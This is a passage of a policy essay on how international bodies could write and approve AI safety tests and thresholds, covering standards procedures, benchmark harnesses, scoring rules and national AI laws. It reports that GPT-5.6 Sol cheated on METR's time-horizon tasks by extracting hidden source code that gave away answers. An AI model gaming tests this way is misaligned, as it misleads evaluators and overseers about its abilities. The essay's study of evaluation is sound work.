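ISO and IEC have since replaced the fast track with an "adoption process". A committee first votes on whether to consider an outside document. If a two-thirds majority agrees, the committee holds the usual ballot. If the comments show that the text needs immediate changes, the process ends or the document goes through ordinary drafting. This makes it harder to repair a large text in a hurry. But an outside organisation can become a "recognized submitter" and send in several documents over two years or more. SAFA, the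 standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could eventually use this route to turn its own tests into international standards.

### Governments and the climate panel

Many people see the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model for an international AI body because it combines expert work with government approval. Scientists write a long report on the published research and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line and by consensus, usually over about a week, but accept the long report as a whole. The scientists attend the session and can reject wording that conflicts with the long report.

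This arrangement has mostly kept governments from inserting false claims, but they can remove true ones that embarrass them. In Berlin in 2014, delegates reviewing a summary on ways to reduce emissions cut figures that grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had grown. Some governments feared that others would use such groupings against them in treaty negotiations. The delegates also cut much of the material on international climate agreements. All of this material stayed in the longer report, which far fewer officials read.

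Approving a report's findings makes it harder for a government to dismiss them later, though it can still refuse to endorse them elsewhere. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on global warming of 1.5°C. At the UN climate conference two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to take note of it.

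Line-by-line approval by governments would work better for a report on the state of the evidence about AI than for a list of models that had failed a test. If testers found that a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, the developer's government might press to soften the wording or leave out the model's name. The body could avoid this by letting governments negotiate the summary and having the testers publish their results directly.

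### Rough consensus among engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, avoids formal votes in its working groups. People take part as individuals, mostly by email, and anyone can join. A chair looks for "rough consensus", meaning the group has considered and answered every serious objection, even if some people remain unhappy. At meetings the chair may ask people to hum for or against an idea to gauge support, but the volume doesn't decide the outcome.

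Pete Resnick, an experienced IETF participant, explained the reasoning in a 2014 IETF guide. If a hundred people support a design and one person points out a flaw that nobody can answer, the group doesn't have rough consensus. But five people can have rough consensus against a hundred if the hundred have no argument that the five haven't already answered. The Swedish recruits would therefore have gained little by turning up without a good technical argument.

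This has been good for technical quality because participants can test many of their disagreements. The IETF grants its highest status only to standards with at least two independent implementations that work together, so a design that fails in practice is hard to defend. Companies have also adopted many of the standards voluntarily because they need their products to connect.

The chair has considerable influence, however, because the chair decides whether the group has answered an objection, subject to appeal. Codex has occasionally asked objectors to do more of the work. When several developing countries complained that draft limits for lead in fruit juice rested on unrepresentative data, Codex postponed final adoption and asked them to supply data within a year, according to USDA. An AI body could likewise ask for data from a country that thought a test misjudged models in its language,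 if the country had help collecting it.

Rough consensus is less useful when people disagree about what they want. An IETF group spent years arguing over which of two video formats web browsers had to support, with patents and licence fees among the main issues. In 2014 it settled on requiring both. An AI body couldn't compromise this way between a strict and a lenient release limit, because any model that meets the strict limit also meets the lenient one.

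### Separating the risk from the choice

The usual remedy is to have experts assess the risk and governments decide how much of it to accept. In Codex, an expert committee called JECFA estimates how much of a substance a person can safely consume, and governments then vote on the standards. This split lets each group do the job it is best placed to do. It also makes clear who is responsible for a bad decision, so a government can't blame the scientists if it approves a dangerous limit despite clear warnings.

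The ractopamine case shows that the division was imperfect even for food. JECFA relied partly on a study of six human volunteers. It divided the highest dose that had shown no effect on the heart, 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, by a safety factor of 50, and rounded the result down from about 1.3 micrograms to 1 to set the acceptable daily intake. The European Food Safety Authority looked at the same study in 2009 and concluded that it was too weak to support any acceptable daily intake. The two groups of experts disagreed over how much evidence was enough to call a dose safe.

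The estimates also depended on what people eat. JECFA's usual calculations did not include lung, so it noted that it might need to set a separate limit for lung if people in China ate a lot of it (American Institute in Taiwan, 2012). JECFA defines an acceptable daily intake as an amount a person can consume over a lifetime "without appreciable risk", and someone has to decide which risks are appreciable.

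A threshold for dangerous AI capabilities involves more of these decisions. Suppose an AI body wants to hold back models that are too good at planning a cyberattack. Its experts decide that a model that succeeds in 50% of attempts is dangerous and one that succeeds in 30% is acceptable. They can't observe a model's true success rate directly, so they give each model 20 attempts and release it if it succeeds at most a set number of times. If the attempts are independent, the chances of a mistake are as follows.

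| Most successes allowed in 20 attempts | Chance of releasing the dangerous model | Chance of holding back the acceptable one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41% | 5% |
| 7 | 13% | 23% |
| 5 | 2% | 58% |

No experiment can show which limit is right. A government that worries mostly about attacks would choose 5, and one that worries mostly about delaying useful models might choose 9. If the experts announced that 7 was the scientific threshold, they would be making that choice for both governments.

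Defenders of the division can reasonably reply that governments could say how often they would accept each kind of mistake, and the experts could then design a test to match. Including more attempts in the test could reduce both kinds of mistake at once, which would deal with the uncertainty from small samples.

But the experts would still have decided that 50% was dangerous and 30% acceptable, and chosen the targets, the tools the model could use, and how much help it got from a skilled person. If the same model succeeds in 30% of attempts alone and 50% with an expert's advice, its classification depends on which kind of attacker the test is meant to represent. Choosing that attacker is partly a question of fact, since some attackers are more common than others, but it also requires a judgement about which attackers matter most, because a rare but skilled attacker may do far more damage.

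The division fails most clearly when the evidence is poor. A food scientist can often measure a dose and its effects, but an AI evaluator has to estimate from a model's test results the chance that someone will use it to cause a disaster, often with no past disaster to check the estimate against. The more assumptions this takes, the more the estimate depends on how cautious the experts are.

Governments and experts would therefore need to work together at the beginning as well as the end. Governments could say which harms and attackers concerned them before the experts designed a test. The experts could then publish several possible thresholds, with the likely mistakes under each, and governments would choose among them but could not change the measurements. The experts' work would still involve value judgements, but the largest ones would be easier to see and challenge.

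### Whether values belong in a technical committee

Some standards experts would prefer to keep such questions out of technical committees. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that committee members have to present their disagreements as technical ones and have little experience with social questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) adds that industry leads the organisations that write AI standards and may lack the incentives and legitimacy to make complex value judgements.

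The committee could then describe only how to measure a risk. Some standards already do this by listing possible measures without setting a pass mark. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that medical standards work reasonably well despite involving difficult values, partly because courts and regulators also hold doctors and drug companies responsible. Governments could likewise use the AI committee's test and each set their own limit.

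But a standard can decide a value question even by leaving it out. If it gives a way to measure a model's skill at cyberattacks but sets no limit, each developer can choose its own limit wherever the law doesn't set one. If it lists three measures without requiring any of them, a developer can report the one on which its model looks safest. A standard's wording can also settle a value question. An ISO and IEC report on AI bias treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness, according to Roberts and Ziosi. But a hiring system could predict an employer's past decisions very accurately and still be unfair, if those decisions were discriminatory.

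The IETF faced this problem in 2000, when it discussed whether internet standards should make it easier for governments to wiretap communications. It decided not to consider wiretapping requirements in its work and said it was taking no moral position. Even so, governments that wanted standard ways to intercept communications had to get them elsewhere, and opponents of wiretapping got much of what they wanted from the IETF.

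Voting rules can exclude values as well. Under the ISO and IEC rule, a vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. Suppose participating members vote 16 to 8 for a standard with a release limit, and three of the eight opponents explain only that the limit accepts too much risk. The committee's leaders may ask whether that is a technical reason, and if they and the countries can't agree, the matter goes to a management board. If the board rules out the three votes, the count becomes 16 to 5, votes against fall from 33% to 24% of the total, and the draft passes. The rule is sensible for the dimensions of a shipping container, because it stops countries from opposing a good design for commercial or political reasons, but when the standard sets a limit on acceptable risk, the rule excludes the most relevant objection.

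Technical committees can't avoid value judgments entirely, but they don't need the final say on them. Fort suggests that safety thresholds suit a group of like-minded countries because the thresholds reflect a shared appetite for risk, but countries outside the group might bear much of that risk. It would be better for experts to approve test methods by something close to rough consensus, with a public answer to each serious objection. Governments would vote separately on the thresholds and could object on any grounds, as long as they gave their reasons.

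A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's seems the fairest available rule for those limits. It would prevent states with frontier developers from accepting risks on everyone else's behalf, and prevent other states from passing limits that the developers' states would never enforce. Because it would also slow agreement, the body could let its expert panel recommend a temporary limit, which would apply for perhaps 90 days unless governments voted to end it sooner.

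## Writing tests that keep pace with the models

Before governments can vote on a limit for dangerous capabilities, someone has to write the test the limit refers to. The test must be precise enough for laboratories in different countries to get the same result, and it must keep working as models improve. These aims conflict, because the more closely a test fits today's models, the sooner it is likely to go out of date.

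### What a test has to specify

The safety institutes of nine countries and the EU work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The first step in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is to define exactly what a test should measure. "Skill at cyberattacks", for example, is too vague, because finding a flaw in a program and using it to break into a company's network are separate abilities, and a model may have only one.

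Evaluators then have to choose the tasks, the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use and how much it may reason. They must also decide whether to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. With the safeguards on, a low score may only mean that the model refused the task.

The scoring rule can change the result just as much. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing each task on any one attempt, and the evaluators allow five independent attempts per task. If they report the average success rate, the model's expected score is 30%. The expected score rises to 83% if they count a task as completed when any attempt succeeds, and falls to 16% if they require at least three successes. A limit of 50% would stop the model's release only under the second rule. The best rule depends on the danger, since an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

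NAAIMES recommends scoring every model the same way, but evaluators can vary the instructions they give each model to find the best it can do. Safety tests usually have this aim, because people who want to misuse a model will also try different instructions. But evaluators who try many instructions on the same questions will find some that happen to suit those questions, which inflates the score. NAAIMES therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions to improve the instructions and keeping 20–30% for the final test.

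### One model with two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The foundation used two harnesses, programs that show the model each game position and carry out its moves.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record of a long game. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

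| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A test of dangerous capabilities would raise the same problem as ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't measure anything dangerous. A release limit of 50% on the Standard harness would block Astra's release at high effort but allow it at medium. On the other harness, the same limit would block it at every setting. More effort doesn't always raise the score. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

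Both harnesses are sensible, because the Standard one compares companies' models under the same conditions and the other is closer to how people use a model in practice. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for realistic settings in July. Preserving the reasoning and condensing the record had raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score. Under a release limit, it would instead benefit from a harness that gave a lower score, because it could then sell the model.

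For a safety limit, the higher score is usually more relevant, since people who misuse a model will look for the settings that work best. ARC Prize now publishes both results with clear labels. Without the labels, it is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did too. The fair comparison was between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the same harness.

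METR (2026) had a different problem in June, when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model often cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, 71 hours when it left out the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

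METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and even the lowest had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. How to count cheating depends on what the test is for. A company that wants reliable help with programming should count it as failure, but a government worried about models that get around restrictions might count it as evidence of skill.

### How long a benchmark lasts

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take an expert days, was useful for less than 18 months. In July 2025, when the set was new, the best model solved 6.3% of it (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra and declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between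 the best models.

That took about 14 months. If a committee had begun turning the problems into a standard in July 2025, it would have published the standard four months too late on the shortest schedule (January 2027) and 22 months too late on the longest (July 2028).

However, the two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's original 50 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Across the whole benchmark, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. Some of the rise in scores may therefore reflect better questions.

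These errors would have been serious in a safety test. If each of the 19 faulty problems had made the grader reject a correct answer, a perfect model could have scored no more than 62% on the original set, and no model would have reached a government's alarm threshold of 70%. The real effect was probably smaller, since errors vary in their effects, but this example shows why someone has to be able to correct a test quickly. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found faults in two problems in January 2026, then regraded old answers or reran the stronger models and adjusted their scores.

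Saturation also matters less for setting a release limit than for ranking models. If a model that scores 60% is already too dangerous to release, nobody needs the test to distinguish 97% from 99%. But once every new model exceeds the limit, governments will want to know which ones are far more dangerous, and they can't learn that from a saturated test.

A specialist group can at least replace such a test quickly. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a set of 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. Each model has a budget of $300 per problem and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Astra scored 3%. But few dangerous capabilities have such a clear check, so a replacement test for help with biological weapons, for example, would take more work to validate.

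### The progress of ISO/IEC 42119-8

SC 42 is trying to standardise the testing of generative AI through ISO/IEC 42119-8, a proposal from Singapore. The proposal covers systems that take a written prompt and produce text. It sets out how to assess their quality, including safety, with methods such as red teaming, and how to interpret and document the results.

The ballot on whether to start the project closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, from the Serbian standards body ISS. The German standards body DIN dates the start of work to 12 September 2025 in *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*. SC 42 considered the draft at its Singapore meeting in April 2026. In June ISO listed the project at stage 20.00, the code for newly registered work, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. Even an 18-month schedule that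 started in September 2025 would run until March 2027.

The document is to be a technical specification, which Roberts and Ziosi say ISO uses where experts do not yet agree well enough for a full standard. That is a sensible choice for a young field. Covering only systems that turn text into text may cause more trouble, because developers increasingly sell agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks on their own. The parts on definitions and documentation should last longer, since evaluators will need to record their settings whatever they are testing.

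IDM reports that Singapore hopes the specification will make results easier to reproduce and compare between countries. The specification could achieve much of this without naming any benchmarks. If it required all evaluators to report the harness, the reasoning effort and how they treated cheating, readers could at least tell when two scores came from different tests.

### What newcomers cost and what they notice

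Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that newcomers kept reopening nearly settled points and misunderstood the procedure. If a test has dozens of settings and every new delegate can reopen any of them, the committee may never finish.

But the interviews don't show how many months this added. People who have worked on a draft for a year may also find a late objection annoying even when it is right.

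The safety institutes' first joint test showed that a team working alone can miss how much scores vary between teams testing the same model. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the public model Llama 3.1 405B on the same primary-school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed NAAIMES, reported that Singapore initially measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The American and Singaporean scores differed even though both teams had put the same worked examples in their instructions.

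The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If Singapore had worked alone, it would have had little reason to doubt its first score.

This is better evidence for having several expert teams than for having many countries. The language tests support including many countries. In the same exercise, the American team tested the model in 14 languages and found it did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written its worked examples in English for every language, and members thought native speakers could help make the test fairer. A country with few AI specialists can notice mistakes of this kind that even the best-equipped laboratory might miss.

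The committee could keep most of this benefit with less delay if it published its reasons for each decision and reopened a decision only for new evidence. A delegate who missed a meeting would have to read the record, but one who showed that a test marked good answers in Swahili as wrong could still get the test changed.

### Tests that not every member can see

Many members would have trouble getting the evidence needed for tests of dangerous capabilities. The leading developers run their best models on their own servers, so outsiders can test only the models a developer gives them access to. Evaluators who get access gain experience, which makes developers more willing to work with them again. An expert from a country without access can study the written method but cannot try it on the models that matter most.

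Even experienced evaluators depend on the developer. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model, and information about incidents inside the company. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

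A standards body would face a further problem if it sent the tests themselves to all its members. Developers train models on so much text that the questions could end up in it, and a model that has seen them may do well from memory. NAAIMES therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private. Some tests would also be dangerous to publish. To test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, evaluators need to know which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like, and that information could also help someone make the weapon.

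A test is harder to keep secret when more members have it. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is about 5% with five members and 36% with the 45 participating members of SC 42. The true figures may be higher, since national committees include employees of companies whose models the test would measure. Even the governments and companies that signed the Paris Declaration agreed to publish only the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, according to the Government of the Netherlands.

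FrontierMath offers a partial solution. Epoch AI has published 12 of its 338 problems and keeps the rest private, so outsiders can judge the style and difficulty without learning the other answers. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and received many of the private problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20, which gives no sign that OpenAI's access helped. A standards body should still keep its questions away from the companies it tests, because otherwise people would have to trust that a company hadn't used them to raise its score.

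The standards body could also let each region write its own secret questions from a common public description. A testing centre in Nairobi would not see the questions from London or Tokyo, but all three could compare a model's results. If the model did well on two sets and badly on the third, the centres would know where to look for a mistake or a leak. Every region would have some questions it had reason to trust, and no single leak would spoil the whole test.

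### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi propose that bodies like ISO and IEC focus on well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to faster organisations. They decided against replacing ISO and IEC altogether because both already have certification systems and links with regulators, which can supply some of the outside pressure a safety standard needs.

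A broad body might require developers to test for certain dangers before release, have an outside evaluator repeat the tests, and disclose the test conditions. Such a rule could last for years. The safety institutes or an industry group would choose the tasks, tools and scoring, and could revise them every few months. One such group, MLCommons, already has a formal link with SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi found that the safety institutes' links with standards bodies appeared weak.

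One objection is that the specialists would hold the real power. If a broad body had set a limit of 100 hours on a model's time horizon, whether GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded it would have depended on how METR treated cheating. Countries might spend two years agreeing on the general rule and then find that a few institutes determined every result. NAAIMES has only one African member, Kenya, and does not include China or any Latin American country.

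A defender could answer that the specialists already have this power, and that a standard would at least give them public duties. That is true today, when their results are mostly advice, but it would be less reassuring if their results could stop a company from releasing a model or allow it to release one that other countries feared.

The broad body could keep some control by regulating how the specialists change a test. Whenever they revised one, they would have to run several older models on both versions and publish the results. Suppose governments had set a limit of 40%, and a model that scored 40% on the old version scored 55% on the new one. The limit would then move to about 55%, unless governments voted to make it stricter or looser. Without this rule, a technical correction could change how much risk governments accept, even though nobody had voted on it.

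The specialists would also have to report results under every reasonable set of test conditions when the choice of conditions affected the outcome, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses. A third of the member states might have the right to send a test back for an explanation, but the test would stay in force in the meantime. These rules would limit the specialists' power, but they would still have more of it than most delegates because they would know far more.

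Fort divides the work by subject. She would leave safety thresholds to like-minded countries and give shared methods of interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, to a globally inclusive body. But she also reports that NIST, the American standards agency, thinks interpretability needs more basic research, so the global body would receive one of the subjects least ready for a standard. Roberts and Ziosi's division uses each group's strengths better, provided that the specialists cannot change the limits.

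### Fast tracks, expiry dates and joint tests

ISO and IEC can save time by accepting outside documents, as they did with Office Open XML. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this is enough, because approval is still slow relative to AI development and the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to control the result. It also saves less time than it seems, since a smaller group has already spent months on the draft.

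Expiry dates can help keep outdated standards from remaining in use. Committees typically revise standards every five years, although they can start sooner, as Fort notes. A test of dangerous capabilities could instead lapse after a year unless the specialists renewed it. It could also come up for review early if the leading models all scored above 90%, or if evaluators found errors in more than a few of its questions.

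If a test lapsed before its replacement was ready, a developer might time a release to fall in the gap. The safest rule would be to keep the old test in force until the new one is ready. A stricter body could stop approving new models until then. That would give developers a strong reason to help with the replacement, but it would also let a slow committee halt releases by failing to finish it.

Joint testing has been quick and has found mistakes that a ballot would probably have missed. The 2024 exercise also included a reading test on which the British team got a result of 73.3 and the American team 82.7. The results differed mainly because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions. A second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom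 led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third and largest exercise tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes one part of it, in which the institutes used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. France and Kenya contributed new tasks. The institutes had two AI models grade the agents' behaviour and compared their grades with those of human reviewers. One model's grades differed from the humans' in about 23% of cases and the other's in about 28%, and in most languages the models' grades were more lenient. If a grader wrongly marked a quarter of all cases as safe, an agent that behaved safely half the time would appear to do so three-quarters of the time.

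In the other part, on cyberattacks, the institutes varied the test conditions for two models. One model did worse as the evaluators made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the testing software on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated their ability. UK AISI cautions that the tests covered few models and had little statistical power. The results still indicate which settings a standard should fix and which an evaluator should adjust for each model.

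Turning these lessons into an agreed text took much longer than running the tests. NAAIMES published its guidance in July 2026, 20 months after the first exercise, which is hardly faster than ISO's shorter schedules. The members were busy with other work too, and the text may last because it doesn't depend on any one benchmark. But it covers only automated tests, mostly ones with simple questions and answers. It leaves out red teaming, most of the special problems of testing agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. A release limit would depend most on these kinds of tests, and the institutes could start running trial versions of them together while the committees are still drafting.

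## Finding where national rules conflict

A developer that passed a common test would still face different laws in each country where it sold its models. Some differences arose by accident in drafting, and a shared text could remove them. Others exist because governments regulate AI for different reasons. A standards body that distinguishes the two can work on a common incident report, for example, and leave the limits of free speech to governments.

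### What the main laws require

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models as well as particular uses of AI. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the European Commission can give smaller models the same status because of their capabilities. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A voluntary code of practice adds details that the Act leaves out, such as reporting deadlines.

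California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that they write themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar thresholds but gives developers less time to report an incident.

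A federal executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so those laws may not last in their present form. The White House accord of September 2026, in which companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, is voluntary.

China regulates AI services that the public can use, regardless of the model's size. Interim rules in force since August 2023 require providers to keep illegal content out of their outputs and to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities.

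Britain has a leading testing institute but no law on frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation. Developers need not give it a model before release, report incidents to it or act on its findings. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would require certain organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But the bill covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, and does not yet cover government services.

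Australia announced its plan on 10 November 2026. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier companies: securing their models, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation, reporting incidents quickly, publishing a safety framework and adapting to new rules. The government has not yet decided which companies would count as frontier developers.

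| Jurisdiction and status | Who is covered | Testing | Incident reports | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: in force | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or that the Commission designates | By the developer; the voluntary code adds outside evaluators in some cases | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
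| California: in force | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | By the developer, under its own framework | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: enacted, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
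| US federal accord: voluntary | Companies that signed | Internal controls and outside auditors | No legal deadline | None |
| China: in force | Public generative AI services of any size | Security assessment by the provider or an outside assessor, for services that could influence opinion | 1 to 4 hours, for network operators after serious cyber incidents | Suspension of service, and fines under other laws |
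| UK: testing voluntary, Bill proposed | No frontier AI law; the Bill covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers | By the AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | 24 hours under the Bill | Fines under the Bill |
| Australia: proposed | Frontier AI companies, still undefined | By independent evaluators | "Rapidly", with no deadline yet | "Significant", with no amount yet |

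A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but outside both state laws. The penalties differ even more. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe but at most $1 million per violation in California. It might follow a standard carefully in Europe and treat a breach in California as a business expense.

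These positions can also change faster than a standard can. Australia promised mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024 and abandoned them in December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that by July 2026 the government had reversed course again and planned to introduce legislation in early 2027. A committee that started an 18-month project in 2024 to suit Australian law would have seen the policy change before it finished.

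### How a European standard gets its legal force

The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for part of the AI Act. Experts draft it, and national standards bodies comment and vote. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if it finds that the text complies, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity only after publication. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it with evidence.

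The Commission announced the first such reference for the AI Act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard, EN 18286:2026, describes a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. Following it gives a company a presumption of conformity with Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The company must still show by other means that its data are good enough and its system accurate enough, because other articles cover those requirements.

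EN 18286 also applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and was not written specifically for frontier models. Until a suitable standard exists, a frontier developer can use the voluntary code of practice to show that it meets its duties, but following the code does not create a legal presumption that it does.

The Commission originally asked for the European standards by the end of April 2025. The first reference came nearly 18 months later, 11 weeks after many of the high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. By then the EU had postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) attributes the postponement mainly to the late standards and to several countries being slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce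 the rules.

A government that ties its law to an international standard would take on the same risk. Anyone able to slow the committee, including a company the law would regulate, could also delay the law. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards organisations fail to deliver. Members of a new body could keep a similar fallback in their national laws.

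CEN and CENELEC could have saved time by adopting more international standards. They plan to adopt some, but Roberts and Ziosi note that a 2024 assessment found others inadequate for the AI Act. According to the Commission's Joint Research Centre that year, the main problem was that the standards focused on risks to organisations rather than to people. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, uses a general definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are those of the organisation using the standard, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

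Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects 200 disabled applicants a year. The company expects complaints to cost it €20,000 and a repair to cost €100,000. Under the ISO/IEC guidance, if it considers only its own objectives, it can record the risk, accept it and leave the software unchanged. Under the AI Act, it would have to reduce the risk even at a loss. The ISO/IEC guidance allows a company to make protecting applicants one of its objectives but doesn't require it to, and European authorities need requirements they can check.

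Although this disagreement appears to be over the definition of one word, a committee might not be able to settle it by editing. If an international text adopted the European definition, companies elsewhere would be asked to accept costs that their own laws may not impose.

The European process has also drawn complaints about secrecy. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The ruling is a problem for ISO and IEC, which sell their standards. An AI body that wants its standards to have legal force in Europe would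 do better to plan to publish them free.

### Differences of wording and format

The easiest differences to remove are in how companies describe the same facts to different authorities. California uses the term "critical safety incident" and the EU "serious incident". Australia's government has accepted a recommendation to consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents". Each government could keep its own term and still accept a common form. The form might cover when the incident happened, when the developer learned of it, which model was involved, which outside systems it reached, which safeguards were switched off and whether anyone had stopped it.

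Different deadlines need not cause conflict either. A developer can meet every fixed deadline for developers in the table by sending a short notice within 24 hours and a fuller account later. The first notice will contain the most mistakes, so the form should let developers correct it without penalty.

A standard could also specify how developers count training operations. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model's initial training and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for later training that teaches it to act as an agent. California counts both, so the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is above the state's threshold. A law with the same threshold that counted only initial training would not cover the model. With a common counting method, regulators would all get the same total but could still set their own thresholds.

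California's law already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Each company can currently choose its own terms, so a standard that described the tests in enough detail could make the frameworks easier to compare. The British committee heard that developers also apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

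### Differences of legal method

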